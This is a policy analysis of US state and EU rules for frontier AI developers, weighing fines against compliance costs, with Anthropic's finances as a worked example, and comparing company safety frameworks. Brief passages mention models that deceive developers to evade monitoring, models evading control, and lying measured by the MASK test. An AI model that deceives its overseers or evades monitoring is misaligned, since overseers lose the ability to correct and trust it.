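# How commercial incentives and risk tolerance limit the regulation that frontier AI developers will accept and obey

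## Which companies are regulated, and what the rules require

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Until 2025, these companies managed the most serious dangers of their models under policies they wrote themselves and could change at will. Binding duties began to apply in the European Union in August 2025, under an act passed in 2024, and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have since enacted their own. The companies lobby on such rules while legislators draft them, then decide how fully to comply. In both cases, a company reaches its commercial limit when obeying a rule, or supporting a proposed one, costs more than it expects to lose by refusing. This limit depends partly on the company's risk tolerance, which is how much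 risk to others it will accept in order to train, use or release a model.

American legislators identify these companies by computing power and revenue. The earliest state law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a rich parent therefore counts as large. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds. New York's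 regulators will have to publish a list of the large developers that file with them. In Illinois, the covered firms include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

All three states' laws target "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the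 same form.

A safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released, or is about to release, a comparable model without such safeguards. An independent evaluator, or auditor, is an outside body that checks a developer's models or safety practices. Blocking power is legal authority to stop a model from being released or used. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. SB 53 itself overrides city and county rules on the subject.

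### The binding rules

SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

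New York then brought its law closer to California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with the legislature's agreement to amend it, and complained in a memorandum of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity". The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

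Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, per LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It follows the other two laws closely but also requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because the big developers operate nationwide. In September 2026 California enacted two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which impose obligations on auditors rather than developers.

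The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply, but the Act's duties bind them whether or not they sign it.

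The California and New York figures in the table come from the enacted texts, including those in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026). The European figures come from the AI Act, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Rule | Main duty | Coverage | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
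| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement filed with the state | Same two thresholds | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
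| Illinois SB 315 | Similar documents and reports, plus an annual independent audit | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 | State sets criteria for "independent verification organizations"; no developer has to hire one | Auditors that seek the designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No fine; loss of designation |
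| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet independence standards | Anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law | January 1, 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents | All general-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

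SB 53, as enacted, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Some secondary accounts put the maximum at $10 million, probably because an earlier version of the bill did; an analysis by the California Legislature lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In Europe, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would face a maximum fine of $300 million. The California law has no rule for counting violations, so a prosecutor might get well over $1 million by treating each missing document or late report as a separate violation, but no one can yet say how a court would rule on that.

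The penalty clauses in California and New York also apply only to *large* frontier developers. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of critical incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under those clauses if it does neither.

### Five kinds of duty

Nearly all the provisions in these laws fall into five categories: disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation, liability and blocking power. Some cost companies much more than others, and the American laws rely heavily on the cheaper ones.

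All three state laws centre on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased models against theft and handles risks from using them internally. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far third parties took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can penalize it for departing from them. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is a little firmer, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten topics rather than how they "approach"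 them. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it has promised to. In practice, a signatory of the Code does much of this through its own safety framework, so the duty most resembles a disclosure requirement, except that the Commission can find the safeguards themselves inadequate.

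California, New York and Illinois require developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to gain time by putting off a conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and New York have the same 24-hour rule.

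The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and New York, companies must report theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model) or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most capable model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under that category. One category of incident is reportable even without harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

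SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to use any. An earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained. The enacted law has no audit requirement, so Illinois is the first state to mandate audits. They begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the auditor examines compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe, and a company with an undemanding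 framework could pass easily.

California's two newer laws may improve auditors without creating demand for them. An organization designated under SB 813 can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids individual auditors to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

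None of the three state laws gives victims of an AI catastrophe a new right to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California does not, but only its Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, and the only private suits its law creates are for employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers. Ordinary injury law still applies. In California, an earlier version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defense against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care, then dropped it. Under the enacted text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

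American law gives regulators almost no power to block a frontier model. The closest thing to a license is in New York, where a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is dangerous. A company that never files risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the assessments it owes. European regulators have more power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine a provider that fails to comply, though companies still need no approval before releasing a model.

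### Voluntary commitments and pending changes

Before any of these laws took effect, companies made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them made commitments to the Biden White House on testing models before release and on security. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen agreed to publish safety frameworks, and to halt work on a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, this provides for an auditor fifteen months before the Illinois deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it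 is legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that breaks any of these promises may damage its reputation or lose customers or staff, but it pays no fine for the breach itself. If it writes the promise into its safety framework, however, it can be fined under SB 53 for failing to follow that framework.

As of early October 2026, no federal statute had preempted the state laws, and the bills in Congress had not been enacted. New York's filing requirement comes next. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that registration starts in November 2026, although the amended act, including its daily fine, does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

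The California and New York acts both include a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as industry best practice. Legislators wanted to make those disclosures consistent and compulsory, which has some value because a company can no longer quietly stop making them. But high compliance rates would be weak evidence that the acts are working. A company may obey every provision by carrying on as before, without narrowing the compliance gap, which is the difference between what a law requires and what would achieve its safety aim. Each of these rules, and any that replace them, should therefore be examined for when it changes what a firm would have done anyway.

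## What a company weighs when it decides whether to comply

Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* treated lawbreaking as a choice that people make by comparing costs with benefits. Applied to a company that cares only about profit, the idea gives a short condition. The company complies with a rule when

C ≤ p × F + M

C is the full cost of complying, p is the chance that the authorities catch and penalize the company, and F is the penalty. M is the other expected costs of breaking the rule, such as lost customers, lawsuits and lost access to a market. The company has reached its commercial limit when C exceeds pF + M.

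C includes only the *extra* cost of the rule, so it is close to zero where a law requires what the company already does. The penalty is multiplied by its probability, so a regulator that catches one breach in ten and fines $10 million deters as much as one that catches every breach and fines $1 million. Becker concluded that governments could save on policing by raising fines. American regulators have little room to do this with frontier AI, because the statutes cap the fine for each violation, and p cannot exceed 1 even if the regulator catches every breach.

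### The parts of the cost

Staff and paperwork are the most visible part of C and, for a large developer, probably the cheapest. Suppose a company assigned 100 people full-time to the state laws, at $500,000 each including overheads. This generous estimate comes to $50 million a year. A company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold could not afford to spend a tenth of its revenue this way, but the sum is minor for the biggest laboratories.

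Compliance delays a release when a company must first finish a test, wait for an auditor or repair a safeguard. It reduces sales when a rule makes the company restrict a product or turn customers away. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and a strict duty to vet customers would put some of it at risk.

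Disclosure can also give rivals valuable information. The state laws let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, which should limit the loss. Outsiders can hardly check how much a leaked secret would hurt a company, so a company that lobbies against a rule can easily exaggerate the harm.

The last part of C is exposure to official discretion, the risk that officials will use the power or information a rule gives them in ways the company cannot predict. Anthropic has reason to take this risk seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department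 of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute.

That dispute was about terms of use, not a breach of a safety statute, but it is relevant to how companies judge safety statutes. A company that has had such a dispute will probably see any rule that lets officials decide case by case as a serious burden, even if the rule's text requires little.

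### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's accounts can serve as a worked example because the company had to publish them to sell shares. It filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 and proceeds of $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI has filed confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it will not list this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so comparable accounts for OpenAI are not yet public.

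Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of the company's ability to bear further burdens. About 90 percent of the loss came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules required Anthropic to book the increase as a loss although it spent no cash. The operating loss, which reflects the running of the business, was $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so it is running close to break-even.

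Revenue in the first half was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, equalled 16 minutes of revenue. In the third quarter alone, revenue was $16.96 billion, or $184 million a day, and the same fine equalled 8 minutes.

For a company with steady revenue, the European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is much heavier, at about 11 days' revenue. It is lighter for a fast-growing company, because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. The growth rate in Mint's report implies that Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Even if its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 had matched the roughly $4.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $220 million. That is little more than one day's revenue at the pace of the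 third quarter of 2026. The maximum rises in 2027, to about $1.5 billion if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 merely equals that of the third.

### The price of a month's delay

Estimating the cost of a one-month delay takes more assumptions. Suppose a new model is ready, the existing models keep selling, and the release would have raised revenue by 5 percent. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $5.65 billion a month, waiting costs about $280 million in sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic pays for most of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so each dollar of lost sales lowers its profit by the other 81 cents. The delay therefore costs about $230 million in profit.

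The 5 percent is a guess, and it may be too low. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 14 percent a month between the second and third quarters. If all that growth depended on new models, a month's wait would cost about $640 million. A rival might also release a better model during that month. If 5 percent of customers' spending moved to the rival and stayed there for a year, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion.

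| Cost to Anthropic | Amount | Time to take in that sum at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum California fine, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum New York or Illinois fine, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 100 compliance staff for a year | $50 million | 6.5 hours |
| Maximum EU fine in 2026 | At most $220 million | 1.2 days |
| One-month delay, new model adds 5 percent to revenue | $230 million | 1.2 days |
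| One-month delay, new model adds 14 percent | $640 million | 3.5 days |
| Maximum EU fine in 2027 | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| One-month delay, 5 percent of spending lost for a year | $2.7 billion | 15 days |

Under California's SB 53, a company is legally required to delay a model only if it has promised to in its safety framework. Suppose a company has promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, and this means waiting a month. Even if detection were certain, p × F would be $1 million and C at least $230 million, so M would have to make up the difference of at least $229 million. Fines for 50 separate violations would still total less than a quarter of the cost of the delay. The guess of 5 percent would have to be more than 200 times too high before a single California fine outweighed the delay.

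From 2027, European fines could be large enough to justify some delays. With M at zero, a 15 percent chance of the maximum fine would justify the cheapest delay in the table, and a chance of about 43 percent would justify the middle one. No European fine would justify a delay if the company expected to lose 5 percent of its customers' spending for a year.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

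Delay is expensive for Anthropic because it has committed to pay for computing power years ahead, while its customers have made few commitments to it. Press estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900 billion, but they count different things.

The lowest figure, which The New Republic took from the Wall Street Journal, covers agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Reuters, in a report carried as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, used an earlier confidential draft and counted at least $518 billion in deals with six partners. About 80 percent of that amount is payable regardless of use or not cancelable. Journalists calculated the figure of about $800 billion themselves. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the October filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion, a total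 that mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. It includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under arrangements that Anthropic can end early. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating such a sum as fixed liabilities.

Anthropic published its total contractual obligations on November 2. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. Mint reports that a later version of the prospectus raised the first figure to $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030.

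The bills due in the coming year matter more to a decision about next month's release than the total for the decade. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, or $191 million a day, which is slightly more than the company took in each day in the third quarter. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI arrangements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic can leave those arrangements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. That might help in a long slowdown, but a one-month delay would be over before the notice expired.

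Anthropic owes these bills whether or not it releases the model, so they shouldn't be counted as a cost of a delay. But because the capacity is already paid for, nearly all the revenue it loses from missed sales is lost profit.

Anthropic's customers pay largely by usage. Many have no long-term contract and can cut or stop their spending "at any time and for any reason", according to the prospectus, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). They can therefore move to a rival quickly. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. So far this freedom has worked in Anthropic's favor. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, including those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express.

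Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand exceeds its computing capacity. If it can sell all its capacity, holding back a new model costs it only the difference between what customers would pay for the new model and what they pay for the old one, so the estimates above may be too high. A pause in *training* could even raise revenue for a while, because the company runs all its capacity as one shared pool and could sell some of what researchers left idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half went on training, research and internal use.

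A training pause would weaken a company's position against its rivals, a loss that its quarterly accounts would not show. The New Republic reports that Anthropic tells investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as holding that it must automate AI research to keep up with rivals, and that either the whole industry should slow down or no one should. On this reading, whether Anthropic can slow down and stay commercially competitive depends mainly on whether its rivals slow down too.

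Anthropic could afford a month's delay. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the flotation raised about $79 billion more. Companies do sometimes accept delays. Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI dropped the planned release of its latest model in late September for similar reasons. These decisions are better evidence of willingness to delay than any statement of intent, and they show that companies can hold a model back for reasons other than the fines in the table. Both companies may still have been acting in their commercial interest, because a serious accident could have cost them far more than the delay.

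### What a company loses by cutting corners

Because the fines are so small, the American laws depend heavily on M. For Anthropic, parts of M are very large. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights, so a scandal that took 1 percent off its value would cost shareholders about $15 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, including those about safety. But share prices also fall when growth is slow. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent after its third-quarter revenue figure came out, or about $60 billion at the same valuation. A chief executive who looks only at the share price therefore has reason to avoid both an accident and the delay that might prevent it.

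Lawsuits by victims add less to M than the size of a possible disaster would suggest, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it has. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Other people bear the harm beyond what the company and its insurers can pay, and the company does not count that harm when it decides whether to comply.

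Part of M also falls on companies that did not cause the incident. Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident involving *any* frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then share the loss from its accident with careful rivals, so each company has less reason to be careful than the industry as a whole has.

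The strongest commercial argument for compliance is that safety may attract customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, some safeguards bring in at least as much money as they cost, so C for those safeguards is zero or less. The number of Anthropic customers that brought in $100,000 or more a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. This growth is consistent with his claim, but businesses may instead have come for Claude's skill at programming or its price.

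Enterprise customers also care about confidentiality, and one of Anthropic's safeguards conflicted with it. When Anthropic released version 5 of Fable and Mythos, two of its most capable models, in June 2026, it said it would keep users' prompts and the models' responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes the policy as unpopular with enterprise customers. Anthropic listed the policy as a business risk, particularly if competitors offered to keep no data. OpenAI announced a no-retention option in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was working on an alternative, and it began introducing an early version within days of the flotation.

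Under the new arrangement, customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but can do so on their own servers. Anthropic will run occasional 15-minute checks for signs of cyberattacks. If its automated systems find something, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot see the data behind it. Anthropic's description alone is not enough to tell whether this catches as much misuse as the old policy. The new design may be better, protecting privacy with little loss of safety, or it may keep Anthropic's investigators from seeing data when they most need it.

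It is also uncertain how many sales Anthropic lost because of the old policy. A risk factor in a prospectus warns of possible losses without measuring them. Mowshowitz includes data retention among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with the poor reception of several Claude models, the quality of OpenAI's Astra model and possibly the season. The order of events is more informative than these guesses. Anthropic kept the safeguard while customers were only complaining, and announced a softer version soon after a rival offered them an alternative. A law requiring every developer to keep the same data would have removed much of that pressure, because customers would have had fewer alternatives.

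### Public-benefit status and founder control

The condition C ≤ p × F + M describes a company that cares only about profit. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to care about more than that, and both are public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. One can allow for this by adding a term, V, for the value that the people in control place on the safety gain itself:

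C ≤ p × F + M + V

Public-benefit status makes it legally easier for V to be above zero. Anthropic's directors are protected from liability if they make an informed and disinterested decision that takes all these interests into account, even if shareholders lose by it, according to *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer carried by CNA. But the status does not set a level for V. The company must report on its public purpose at least once every two years, and the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue if the board neglects the purpose, provided they hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, which is a small stake in a company of this size. People whom an unsafe model might harm have no such right unless they own shares. Judges also have very few court decisions to guide them. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises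 to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is stricter on paper. It requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions. But someone must still decide which questions count as safety questions and what the mission requires.

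Anthropic's seven co-founders largely control the company through a single jointly held share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Such control is fairly common in technology companies. According to The New Republic, Mark Zuckerberg has 60.4 percent of the votes at Meta with 13.4 percent of the economic ownership.

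Because the founders control Anthropic, investors cannot remove its leaders for delaying a model or for releasing one whose safety worries them. The founders can choose to accept a high C, but they still have to pay for computing and keep customers who are free to leave. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the flotation, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" in training and deploying its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise expresses a very high V from one of the people who set it, but no outside body can hold him to it.

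The founders' financial stake may also shrink over time. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares, and Mint reports that each can sell or give away up to 98 percent of the stock held at the IPO without losing a say in the controlling vote. Founders who did so would gain less from releasing a model early and lose less if an accident or lawsuit lowered the share price, so their decisions would depend less on M and more on their own judgment of acceptable risk.

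## How companies set the level of risk they will accept

Companies state in their safety frameworks how much risk they will accept. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Under a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, tests whether a model has it, requires safeguards if it does, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

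### From a dangerous capability to a release

Under OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Companies test for this ability with questions written by biologists and with trials that measure how much better novices do when they have the model. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. The next threshold, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers and requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

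Risk tolerance affects each of these steps, beginning with the choice of baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not loosen as rivals release stronger models. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta could conclude that its own adds little risk.

Tests rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, so a company also needs a policy for unclear results. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its controls in August after concluding that its Astra model may have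 reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two companies with identical thresholds could therefore run very different risks, depending on how sure each must be that a model has crossed a threshold before it acts.

### Five frameworks compared

None of the five biggest American developers gives an outside body the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

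The table gives the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the latest dated versions of the other two. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026.

| Company | Numerical tolerance | Who decides | Who can overrule | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None for harm | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, when marginal risk is central to the case | In effect: the firm duty to delay depends on what rivals do |
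| OpenAI (April 2025) | None for harm | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | None for harm | Internal governance bodies | No outside body | Yes: adoption may depend on other developers adopting similar measures |
| Meta (2025) | None for harm | Senior managers | No outside body | Not express, but the "uniquely enable" test could work like one |
| xAI (2025) | Limits on test scores | Unclear | No outside body | Unclear |

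xAI's best-known number is a limit of 50 percent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, alleges that the company exceeded it within a week. Even if xAI kept to the limit, it would not be a tolerance for harm. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases passes, and no one knows what chance of a catastrophe that score implies.

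OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025 and says it would use the clause cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's, so the risk it will accept depends partly on its least careful serious rival. OpenAI promises to announce any relaxation and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The second promise limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whose are stronger.

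### What a stated tolerance would look like

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write down their criteria for accepting a risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria. The Code does not set the acceptable level, so a company with a high risk tolerance can comply if it can justify that tolerance to the Commission.

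Regulators of older industries express acceptable risk in numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or about one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors. American and European regulators want any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours.

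Engineers can estimate these figures because they have decades of data on how pumps, valves and engines fail. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic harm, and attackers and deceptive models, unlike mechanical parts, adapt. If a company promised to keep the chance that its models would contribute to 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year, it could not prove that it had kept the promise. But outsiders could compare its figure with those of other companies and ask about any changes to it, which they cannot do with wording like "sufficiently minimize".

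### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. However, the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the policy only "implicitly" required a pause in training. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

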